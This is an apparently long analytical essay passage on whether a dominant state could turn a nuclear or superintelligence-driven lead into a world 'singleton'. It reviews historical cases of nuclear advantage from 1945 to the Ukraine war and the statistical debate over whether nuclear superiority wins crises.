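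Craig argues more convincingly about what a world state would need than about whether anyone will create one. The danger of nuclear war gives all states a reason to want a solution, but the same was true in 1946, when only one country had the bomb and the problem was much simpler. Deudney's proposal has the advantage that states would give up less, though Craig is probably right that it would need more central power than Deudney wants. Either proposal, if successful, might qualify as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. A dominant state could help build one peacefully, but it would have to hand its own arsenal to an authority it did not control.

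## Historical cases of nuclear advantage

For four years after August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not use them to take control of the world, or even to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Several states have since had a large advantage over an opponent in a nuclear contest, and none has used it to become anything like a singleton. The reasons differ by case, and only some would apply to a state with a much greater lead.

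| Case | Leader's advantage | Rival's means of reply | What the leader wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The only atomic bombs | An army able to overrun Western Europe | International control of atomic energy; a secure Western Europe | The Soviet Union built a bomb; Western Europe stayed out of its control |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1950–61 | Roughly ten times as many weapons, or more | The same army and a growing arsenal | To contain Soviet power and hold West Berlin | Both aims largely succeeded; the Soviet arsenal grew |
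| Cuba, 1962 | Eight times as many weapons, and local superiority | A few dozen long-range missiles, and shorter-range ones in Cuba | Removal of the missiles from Cuba | The Soviet Union removed them in return for concessions |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Over 10,000 weapons against about 50 | A small arsenal and a huge army | Border talks and an end to Chinese attacks | China agreed to talks and kept its arsenal |
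| United States and North Korea, since the 1990s | Overwhelming economic and military superiority | Artillery near Seoul, later nuclear missiles | Nuclear disarmament | North Korea kept and enlarged its arsenal |
| United States and Russia over Ukraine, since 2022 | A much larger economy and stronger conventional forces | One of the world's two largest arsenals | To help Ukraine resist without fighting Russia | Western aid grew, but NATO did not enter the war |

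### The American monopoly

The American arsenal was tiny for most of this period. The official totals in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) are lower than those Gartner gives for the same years in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | US weapons, official total | US weapons, Gartner | Soviet weapons |
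|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

In September 1945, American planners estimated that they would need at least 123 bombs to destroy the main Soviet cities. In the spring of 1947, the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. According to official figures, it did not have 123 until 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

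Delivering the bombs was also difficult. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the first delivery system as a B-29 bomber carrying a single weapon. The Air Force did not decide to build a strong intercontinental atomic force until the end of 1947 (Moody, 1995, *Building a Strategic Air Force*), and tight budgets then held it back. In late 1948 it had about 60 bombers modified to carry atomic bombs, according to the website Weapons and Warfare, and crews attacking by radar at night could not be sure of dropping a bomb within a mile or two of the target. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed buildings out to about 1.3 miles, so a crew that missed by two miles might have left its target standing.

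American war plans reflected these limits. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes Pincher, a 1946 plan for bombers to attack Soviet industry from Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for an invasion. In 1949 a military committee studying an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight.

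The plan in force at the end of that year was called Offtackle. Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that it assumed the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe whatever the bombers did. Under the plan, the Western allies would hold Britain and North Africa, and later fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. The Soviet Union therefore had a deterrent before it had a bomb, because its army could conquer the countries that the United States most wanted to protect, although it could not attack American cities on a large scale.

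### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. It was the closest the United States came during its nuclear monopoly to proposing a single authority over the most powerful weapons of the time. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had deliberately left out enforcement, to avoid suggesting that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, as quoted in a Department of Energy history.

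The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later by proposing to ban atomic weapons. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan from taking effect.

According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin's papers show that he followed the negotiations closely. After a Soviet scientist warned that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification, Stalin approved adding a call for permanent international inspection to the Soviet position. But he had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up and knew Truman would not give up American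 weapons either.

The American nuclear monopoly may even have made agreement harder. Holloway finds that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that any concession would invite further pressure. American diplomats first met this policy, which Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness", in September 1945, when they had hoped that the bomb would make him more flexible. Stalin had no nuclear weapons, but he was able to resist diplomatic pressure from a state that had recently used two, partly because nobody gave him an ultimatum.

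### Proposals to force the issue

Some people thought the United States should give the Soviet Union an ultimatum. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War and wanted a world government with a monopoly of the most modern weapons. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States lead a confederation of states and press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet leaders still refused after being given time to consider, Russell thought war would be justified, and wrote that a pretext "would not be difficult to find".

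Scholars still dispute whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994) argues that Russell called for war only if the Soviet Union refused certain terms, not unconditionally. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, agrees and argues that Russell meant the threat to prevent war. But Bone recounts that in November 1950 members of the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on "the desirability of a preventive war".

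The distinction is fair to Russell's motives, but it would have mattered less in practice. If Stalin had refused, somebody would have had to carry out the threat, and his behaviour at the time suggests that he might well have refused. Russell would also accept war only against an opponent who could be beaten "without a completely exhausting struggle". Military planners did not think they could meet that condition, and their Offtackle plan envisaged something like a repeat of the Second World War. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and going ahead without it if it declined. That would have avoided a war but left the most important rival outside.

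Similar ideas circulated in the American government. Gentile describes a 1947 report by the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, whose members included senior officers and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The board argued that the United States should redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded the report to the White House and marked the relevant paragraphs for President Truman. They did not argue against the proposal, but they acknowledged that the decision was political. Truman never adopted it, and he wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace.

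The debate became public in August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive attack in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the main argument for attacking, that America's effective superiority would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink. The bargaining models explain preventive war by the same reasoning, except that here the leading power was the one worried about decline.

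### Why the monopoly did not produce a world order

The Berlin blockade tested the American nuclear monopoly most directly. In June 1948 Stalin cut the land routes to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. Truman sent B-29s to Europe the following month as a signal, although the Air Force had not modified them to carry atomic bombs. The Americans and British supplied the city by air, Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly did not deter him from challenging the United States in a place where his army was much stronger. Either the monopoly or the prospect of another conventional war may have discouraged him from going further.

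A shortage of bombs is one of four common explanations for American restraint. It accounts well for the first two or three years, when the United States could not have destroyed the Soviet Union. It is a poor explanation for later restraint, because the arsenal grew roughly sixfold between 1949 and 1953 and the United States still did not attack.

Soviet conventional strength lasted longer and probably mattered more. If the United States had attacked the Soviet Union to make Western Europe safe, the Soviets would have begun by overrunning Western Europe. An American leader who did not care about the Europeans would have been much less deterred.

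The third explanation is moral and political restraint. Sam Winter-Levy, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, said that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Anderson's dismissal supports this. But Truman had ordered the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and always defended them, and in 1948 he endorsed a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons promptly in a war. Gentile also warns that Truman's memoirs describe the late 1940s in terms of a theory of deterrence that became official thinking only later. The restraint was real, but its strength is hard to judge because American leaders never had to give up an easy victory to maintain it.

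Uncertainty about how long the American nuclear monopoly would last could have either encouraged or discouraged action against the Soviet Union. Washington expected the monopoly to last several more years, which made action seem less urgent, though some officers predicted a Soviet bomb fairly soon. After the Soviet test of August 1949 settled the question, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and, once the Korean War began, a large military build-up. His response suggests that he had not held back earlier only because he thought he had more time.

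Military weakness and Europe's vulnerability therefore seem enough to explain why the United States imposed no world order before 1949. Moral and political restraint may also have been enough, but the evidence does not show this. The United States never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, so its conduct is weak evidence of what a government would do with one, and an equally weak baseline for his suggestion that an AI would be less restrained.

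### Superiority in the 1950s

The United States kept a large nuclear lead after it lost its monopoly. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of an Indian disarmament coalition, lists 1,436 American weapons and 120 Soviet ones in 1953, and 27,387 American weapons and 3,322 Soviet ones in 1962. The ratio fell only from about 12:1 to 8:1, but the number of Soviet weapons that an American attack would have had to destroy rose by more than 3,000.

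The best time to attack an unfinished arsenal was probably the early 1950s, when some senior U.S. officers still considered preventive war realistic. President Eisenhower thought about it more seriously than his public statements suggest. In September 1953 he wrote privately that an endless arms race might force the United States to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. He never started one, and in 1954 he told reporters that there were "all sorts of reasons" against preventive war, including moral and political ones.

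By then the hydrogen bomb had changed what leaders expected from a war. Winston Churchill wrote to Eisenhower in 1954 that four or five such bombs could kill several million people in London. Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear states all regarded nuclear war as unacceptable and knew that the others did too. Each side still had an incentive to strike first in a crisis, because the United States might have destroyed much of the Soviet long-range force and the Soviet Union risked losing that force if it waited. But neither believed that striking first would let it escape retaliation.

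The Soviet Union could deter an American attack without being able to hit many American cities. It concentrated at first on medium-range bombers and missiles, which could hit American bases and aircraft carriers around its borders, as well as the cities of America's allies. When Truman gave the impression in November 1950 that he might use atomic bombs in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington for reassurance. A dominant power that relied less on allies and foreign bases would be harder to deter in this way.

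The Korean War also showed that a nuclear lead could do little for an army in the field. China had no nuclear weapons when it intervened in late 1950 and drove American forces back. Some Chinese leaders feared an atomic attack, while others argued that their alliance with the Soviet Union, which then had about five bombs, would deter one. American officials found few good targets in Korea, feared a wider war if they bombed China, and faced strong opposition from their allies. The small Soviet arsenal may have added to the fear of a wider war, but it was only one of several reasons for American restraint.

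Threats worked better when the demand was small. In 1955 and 1958, Eisenhower signaled that he might use nuclear weapons if China attacked the offshore islands held by Taiwan, and Taiwan still held the islands when each crisis ended. China had no nuclear weapons of its own. But Holloway thinks Mao mainly wanted to make a political point. If so, Mao may not have planned an invasion for the United States to deter.

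In the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union made the threats even though it was the weaker nuclear power. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded in 1958 and again in 1961 that the Western powers accept a change in the city's status, and set a six-month deadline each time. He had overwhelming conventional superiority around the city and hoped the West would back down. Eisenhower and then Kennedy refused, and Khrushchev let both deadlines pass and settled for the Berlin Wall. In 1961 the Kennedy administration also explored a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces, when satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared, but Kennedy did not order one despite this favourable balance.

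### Cuba, 1962

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba with about 50,000 Soviet troops. He wanted to protect the island from an American invasion and, probably more importantly, to improve the Soviet Union's poor strategic position. The United States had 203 intercontinental missiles and 144 on submarines, while the Soviet Union had 36 and 72. The United States also had a great advantage in bombers and in bases near its opponent. Missiles in Cuba would have quickly brought more American cities within range.

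American spy planes found the launch sites in October, before the missiles were operational. Kennedy considered air strikes and an invasion, but chose a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States got its main demand, the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, which fits the view that nuclear superiority helps in a crisis. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and arguably more at stake in missiles so close to its coast. We cannot tell from one case how much each of these advantages mattered. The Soviet Union also gained something, since Fidel Castro's government survived and the United States gave up some of its own missiles.

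Despite American nuclear superiority, Kennedy was unwilling to risk a nuclear exchange over Cuba. The Soviet long-range arsenal was small and fairly vulnerable, but a few dozen missiles might have survived an American strike, and these, along with the weapons already in Cuba, were enough to make him careful. Khrushchev still could not keep the weapons he had put there. On the three questions that distinguish a singleton from a weaker form of dominance, the United States could limit Soviet actions abroad but could not remove the Soviet arsenal or dictate Soviet domestic policy.

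The crisis also nearly got out of control. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on a knotted rope, and that the knot might become too tight for even the man who tied it to undo. Castro urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded, which Khrushchev firmly rejected. Norris considers it lucky that the crisis happened before both sides had mature nuclear forces. He also argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American technical advance, so the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor take advantage of it. He is largely right that the United States could not sustain its superiority, since the Soviet Union reached rough parity within about a decade. But the claim that the United States could not take advantage of it is too strong, because superiority may have helped a little in Cuba.

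### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. By 1969 it had about 50 weapons, while the Soviet Union had more than 10,000. Chinese bombers and medium-range missiles could threaten cities in the Soviet Far East but could not reliably reach Moscow.

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed two weeks later. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leaders, but the operator refused to connect him. Soviet pressure grew, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. Similar hints reached other governments.

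The threats had an effect. Chinese leaders met Kosygin at Beijing airport in September. In October they so feared a surprise attack that most of them left the capital and the army went on alert. Border talks began on 20 October. But the Soviet Union did not attack, and China kept its nuclear programme and did not accept the Soviet position on the border. In 1991 the two countries agreed that Zhenbao belonged to China.

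China's small nuclear arsenal did not deter the Soviet Union from making nuclear threats or make Mao feel safe. It may have helped to deter an attack, since Soviet planners could not be sure of finding every weapon. But they also had to consider the American reaction and the prospect of a long war against the world's most populous country. President Nixon had told his advisers that he did not want to see China crushed. The Soviet Union got China to negotiate, which it might also have done if China had had no nuclear weapons, but lost its best chance to eliminate the arsenal while it was still small.

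### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest example of a very weak state that a nuclear arsenal now protects. Fearon notes in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that its population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7 per cent of the United States'. He argues that before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power.

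Conventional weapons and alliances can also deter an attack. The United States did not attack North Korea in 1968, when it seized the American spy ship *Pueblo*, or in 1994, when the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea had no nuclear weapons in the first case and at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs in the second, but its artillery could hit Seoul and it had a defence treaty with China. These protections gave it time to build a nuclear arsenal. Iran had no comparable protection in June 2025, when the United States bombed its main uranium enrichment sites.

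In 1994 the United States agreed to provide fuel and help with civilian reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium production. May (1996), in *Rivalries Between Nuclear Power Projectors*, thought this might settle the nuclear question, although it only delayed the contest between American and Chinese influence. He expected the concessions to strengthen North Korea much more than a few nuclear weapons would. North Korea's leaders evidently decided otherwise. The agreement broke down in 2002. They tested a bomb in 2006 and, in 2017, missiles that could reach the United States.

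President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017 and then met its leader, Kim Jong Un, three times, but neither approach persuaded Kim to disarm. In September 2022, North Korea passed a law that declared its nuclear status irreversible and provided for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacked its leadership. By 2025, outside experts estimated that it had around 50 warheads. The United States also could not prevent it from sending troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine.

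May doubted that small deterrents would work in a crisis. He was thinking of Central European states facing Russia, which could advance in steps too small to justify nuclear retaliation. North Korea's arsenal has probably made an invasion much less likely, but this does not refute May, because the United States has not tried to take North Korean territory piece by piece.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

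Russia has a large, fully developed nuclear arsenal. Its war in Ukraine shows how far a conventionally weaker state can extend nuclear protection beyond its own territory. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. The United States and its allies did not send troops or enforce a no-fly zone. President Biden said direct fighting between NATO and Russia would be the Third World War. They did send increasingly powerful weapons: rocket artillery in 2022, Western tanks in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024 Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American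 long-range missiles into Russia. Putin responded by approving a nuclear doctrine with a lower threshold for use and firing a new medium-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

The threats therefore deterred direct intervention but only slowed other help. Shortages, training and domestic politics may have caused some of the delay. NATO might also have stayed out of a war with a large conventional power without nuclear weapons, though this seems less certain.

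Putin also tried to enlarge the area that Russia's arsenal protected. In September 2022 he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means, said he was not bluffing, and then announced the annexation of four Ukrainian provinces. American officials took the danger seriously, and Biden compared it to the Cuban missile crisis. Ukraine still recaptured the city of Kherson, in one of the four provinces, that November. It invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 it used drones smuggled into Russia to destroy nuclear-capable bombers. Through the end of 2025, Russia had not responded to any of these attacks with a nuclear weapon. Calling a piece of land vital does not easily convince others that a state would accept a nuclear war over it.

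Western pressure also did not give the United States more control over Russia's arsenal. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Ukraine once had thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, although Moscow controlled the launch codes for the long-range ones. May recounts that Ukraine at first wanted to keep the weapons but had little choice after the United States and Russia jointly proposed that it give them up. Ukraine is the only country in these cases that outside powers persuaded to surrender its weapons. They succeeded because the two strongest nuclear states wanted the same thing and Ukraine could not yet use the weapons independently. A single dominant state facing a hostile rival with a working arsenal would have neither advantage.

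### Limits of the historical evidence

There are only six cases, and they are not independent. The United States was the leading power in all but one, and political leaders on both sides drew lessons from earlier crises. None of the leading powers was trying to gain complete control of its rival, so the absence of a singleton is little evidence of how such an attempt would go. Even if all six had been serious, independent attempts, their failure would not rule out a fairly high chance of success. If each attempt had a 39 per cent chance of working, all six would fail about 5 per cent of the time.

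Motives are also hard to establish, sometimes even for the people involved. Eisenhower believed that his nuclear threats had ended the Korean War, whereas the Russian archives suggest that Stalin's death was the key event. In 1956 Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with missiles during their attack on Egypt, and concluded from their withdrawal that nuclear bluffs worked, but most historians attribute the withdrawal much more to American financial pressure. Both men based later policies on these beliefs, which were probably mistaken.

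Gavin observes in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2019) that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want lessons. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) adds that neither the leading theories nor the histories have fully explained important American decisions about nuclear weapons. Records are particularly incomplete for recent cases. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows how seriously Putin considered using a nuclear weapon in 2022, and historians may not be able to read the relevant documents for decades.

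The main difficulty in applying these cases is that no past leader had a lead like the one some people expect from superintelligence. The United States in 1948 had a weapon nobody else could make, but it could not find most of the military targets it would have wanted to destroy, deliver many bombs or protect Western Europe. A state with much better intelligence, weapons and defences might face none of these problems. But it might also take years to turn an invention into forces it trusted, as the United States did after 1945, and its rivals would already have working arsenals, while the Soviet Union in 1948 was still rushing to build its first bomb.

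## Statistical studies of nuclear threats and nuclear superiority

The crises that historians study most closely may not be typical, so political scientists have compiled lists of every crisis or threat that fits a definition and checked whether states with nuclear weapons, or with more of them, get their way more often. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett did this in the 1980s for crises between 1900 and 1980. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), they concluded that seeking nuclear superiority was unlikely to be the most effective way for the United States to protect itself or its allies. Later researchers have had more data and better methods but still disagree, partly because nuclear-armed states have rarely confronted one another.

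### Two answers in the same journal

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two articles that seem to contradict each other. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) concluded that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) concluded that the state with the larger arsenal is more likely to win a crisis between nuclear powers. Two months later all three scholars argued about their results in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining* (2013), a four-part exchange on the blog Duck of Minerva.

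| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001 | International Crisis Behavior, 1946–2001 |
| What counts as a case | A demand to change the status quo, backed by a threat of force | One state's confrontation with one opponent, where both have nuclear weapons |
| Number of cases | More than 200 | 52, from 20 crises |
| Success | The target complies | The state achieves its basic goals |
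| Main result | Nuclear states succeed 20% of the time, other states more than 30% | The state with more weapons succeeds 53% of the time, its opponent 15% |
| Chief weakness | Omits opponents who yielded before anyone threatened them | Very few crises, each counted at least twice |

Sechser and Fuhrmann gave two reasons for their result. A state cannot use nuclear weapons to seize something it wants intact, and carrying out a nuclear threat would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps military intervention. Few demands are worth those consequences, since the state making them has usually managed without what it wants. For example, Pakistan has survived for decades without the rest of Kashmir, so India has good reason to doubt that Pakistan would destroy New Delhi to get it.

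They counted every compellent threat by a nuclear-armed state, whether or not the state mentioned nuclear weapons. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, explains that many scholars believe an arsenal gives a state leverage even when nobody mentions it. If so, nuclear states' threats should succeed more often in general.

Chance alone could fairly easily produce the gap between success rates of 20 and 30 per cent, so the lower rate does not mean that nuclear weapons are a handicap. Downes and Glaser (2024) report in *Compelling with the Bomb* that the 2017 book identifies 50 compellent threats by nuclear states, so a 20 per cent success rate would represent about ten successes.

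A failed threat also doesn't mean that the target resisted successfully. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of recent American failures includes threats against Panama, Iraq, Afghanistan and Serbia. None of these countries had nuclear weapons, and the United States attacked all of them.

Kroenig's theory is a version of the brinkmanship model in which having more weapons than the opponent raises a state's resolve. He tested it with a regression that controlled for conventional strength, second-strike capability and what each side had at stake. His percentages correspond to about 14 successes in 26 confrontations for the states with more weapons, and 4 in 26 for their opponents. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, reports that states with more weapons are over ten times more likely to achieve their goals. The percentages in his article differ by a factor of only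 about three and a half, so the larger figure probably depends a good deal on the statistical model.

### How the same crises support both sides

Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the superior side had won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. Kroenig answered that many crises have no winner. By his count, at least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 crises and at least one inferior state did so in 4.

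Kroenig is right that the comparison with a coin flip is misleading. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's own table, eight of the ten crises that the superior side failed to win had no winner. The inferior side won the other two, over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and Angola in 1975. Superior states therefore seldom lost, but they failed to get what they wanted about half the time. A draw may be enough for a rival defending its independence, but a state trying to establish a singleton would have to win.

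The two sides also disagreed about how to count crises. Kroenig counted the Cuban missile crisis twice, as an American victory and as a Soviet defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared this to an exit poll that lists every voter twice. Kroenig replied that this is standard practice, because both states in a crisis can achieve their goals, or neither can. That justifies recording each state's result separately, but two results from the same crisis provide much less evidence than results from two unrelated crises.

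Alliances further complicate the count. Kroenig compared the Soviet arsenal separately with those of the United States, Britain and France, so the Berlin Wall crisis counted as one defeat for the superior side (the United States) and two victories (the Soviet Union over Britain and France). Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the American arsenal protected both allies. If the Soviet Union counts as inferior in those two pairings, the superior side's record changes from about 14 victories and 4 defeats to 12 and 6. When Sechser and Fuhrmann combined allies' arsenals throughout the data, the effect of superiority disappeared.

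Kroenig called this unreasonable and gave the example of the Suez crisis of 1956, in which the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw. Crediting Britain with American nuclear weapons makes no sense in a dispute where the two governments were opposed. Neither rule works for every crisis, so researchers would have to decide case by case who was supporting whom. With only 20 crises, a few such decisions can change the result.

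The choice of cases matters as much. Kroenig's list includes the Congo crisis of 1964, when the United States flew in Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. He counted this as an American victory, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. He also counted the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995, in which American ships may have deterred a Chinese attack but did not compel China to give anything up. Kroenig responded that the line between deterrence and compellence is often unclear. The Cuban missile crisis could be either, depending on whether the status quo was the situation just before or just after the missiles arrived.

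Kroenig also attacked his opponents' dataset. In some of their models, states with weaker conventional forces or no nuclear weapons made more successful threats, which he thought so implausible that the data must be wrong. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are surprising. Their argument is stronger. The odd result also has a plausible explanation, since a powerful state may need to make open threats only against its most stubborn opponents.

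### Reanalyses of the superiority finding

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and first corrected an error in how it was grouped. Kroenig had tried to allow for the connection between the two entries for each confrontation, but the error sorted the 26 confrontations into only 17 groups. Correcting it raised the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if superiority had no effect, from 0.003 to about 0.04. A further correction for the small sample raised it to 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance. The evidence is therefore weaker than Kroenig reported, but this does not show that superiority has no effect.

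They then proposed seven changes to the coding. For example, they removed France from the 1961 Berlin crisis because it had no usable nuclear weapons until 1964, and recorded the Sino-Soviet conflict of 1969 as a stalemate instead of a Soviet victory. They treated neither India nor Pakistan as superior in 1999 and 2001 because estimates of the two arsenals overlapped.

To test how much these judgements mattered, Higgins and colleagues generated 200 versions of the data at each level of confidence in their changes, applying each change at random with that probability. At only about 5 per cent confidence, the superiority result was no longer significant even at the looser 0.10 level. The result was already close to that threshold, so this is less damaging than it sounds, but the finding would survive only if the original coding were almost beyond dispute.

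A deeper problem is that the side with the larger nuclear arsenal also had the stronger conventional forces in all but two confrontations, both between the United States and the Soviet Union. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of two advantages that almost always occur together. When the researchers measured conventional superiority as a yes or no, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.38.

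Higgins and colleagues found a stronger relationship between winning and having an assured second strike. It remained significant at the 5 per cent level in all but two of the versions they tried. This fits the theory that the number of weapons that would survive an attack matters more than the total. But the finding is only suggestive, because it comes from the same few crises and because states with survivable arsenals also tend to be powerful in other ways.

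Later critics have questioned whether counting warheads measures superiority. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, used archives and interviews to show that American and Soviet leaders understood the nuclear balance inconsistently and subjectively. Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* cites his example of a year in which the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads but had loaded barely half of them on delivery vehicles. When Logan re-examined Kroenig's models, he found that superiority was not a significant factor in crisis outcomes.

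In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Macdonald argue that nuclear crises work in different ways, so studies that combine them reach different results depending on which crises they include. Even the Cuban missile crisis is hard to classify. Bell and Macdonald judged that the United States had no military incentive to use nuclear weapons first in 1962, but their critics in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) examined both sides' forces and American officials' beliefs and argue that it did.

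Preble and Ruiz find that supporters of nuclear superiority rely heavily on four crises: the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet conflict, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999. Kroenig counts all four as victories for the superior side. Counting them as draws would reduce the superior side's total from 11 crises to 7, against 4 for the inferior side. A modest advantage might remain, but nobody could be confident of it.

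The theory behind the finding is also in dispute. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser argued that Kroenig had not overcome the standard case against superiority under mutually assured destruction, which is that a state would still lose its own cities even if it could destroy more of its opponent's.

### Disputes that never become crises

All these studies leave out disputes in which one side gave way before anyone recorded a threat or a crisis. This selection effect can make a powerful state look weak, as the following invented figures illustrate.

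| | Nuclear-armed leader | Non-nuclear state |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Opponent yields before any threat | 70 | 20 |
| Disputes that reach a threat | 30 | 80 |
| Threats that succeed | 6 | 24 |
| Success rate in the data | 20% | 30% |
| Share of all disputes the state wins | 76% | 44% |

The success rates in the data are close to those Sechser and Fuhrmann found. The leader got its way in far more disputes, but a researcher who saw only the threats would conclude that it was worse at coercion. Its weaker opponents had already yielded without being threatened, so it threatened only the determined ones.

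The data also leave out demands that a leader never makes because it expects a refusal, and this omission makes the leader look stronger than it is. Suppose the leader in the table would like to make another 100 demands of its nuclear-armed rivals, such as that they disarm or change their governments, but knows they would refuse. If these are counted, it gets what it wants in only 76 of 200 cases, or 38 per cent. Such demands include the ones that would matter most to a singleton.

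The size of a demand affects the success rate too. A strong state that demands a province and a weak state that demands a village might each succeed half the time, but the strong state would gain much more. Researchers have no good measure of what each side ends up with, so they mostly count how often targets comply.

Fanlo and Sukin (2023) found evidence of this sort of selection. In crises between states with arsenals of similar size, the state with more weapons was more likely to win, but it had no such advantage when the arsenals were very unequal. They argue that a vastly inferior state usually gives way before a crisis begins, because a nuclear war could annihilate it. It holds out when giving way would also threaten its existence. Unequal crises therefore mostly involve weaker states that care a great deal about the outcome.

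This is close to what Powell's model predicts for a dominant state and a small nuclear power. But Fanlo and Sukin tested their theory on Kroenig's cases, so their results share the problems of his small sample.

Other evidence on selection is mixed. Downes and Glaser note that Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear states make threats only when the stakes are highest, though critics have questioned how they measured stakes. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examines whether superiority affects who starts a crisis, and its results count against the view that the nuclear balance matters. If superiority frightened opponents into yielding early, it would probably have affected which crises began.

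Downes and Glaser avoid part of the problem by counting only threats to use nuclear weapons that demanded a change in the status quo. They found ten since 1945 and judge that three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Ten cases are too few to estimate a general success rate. Even if they were independent, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

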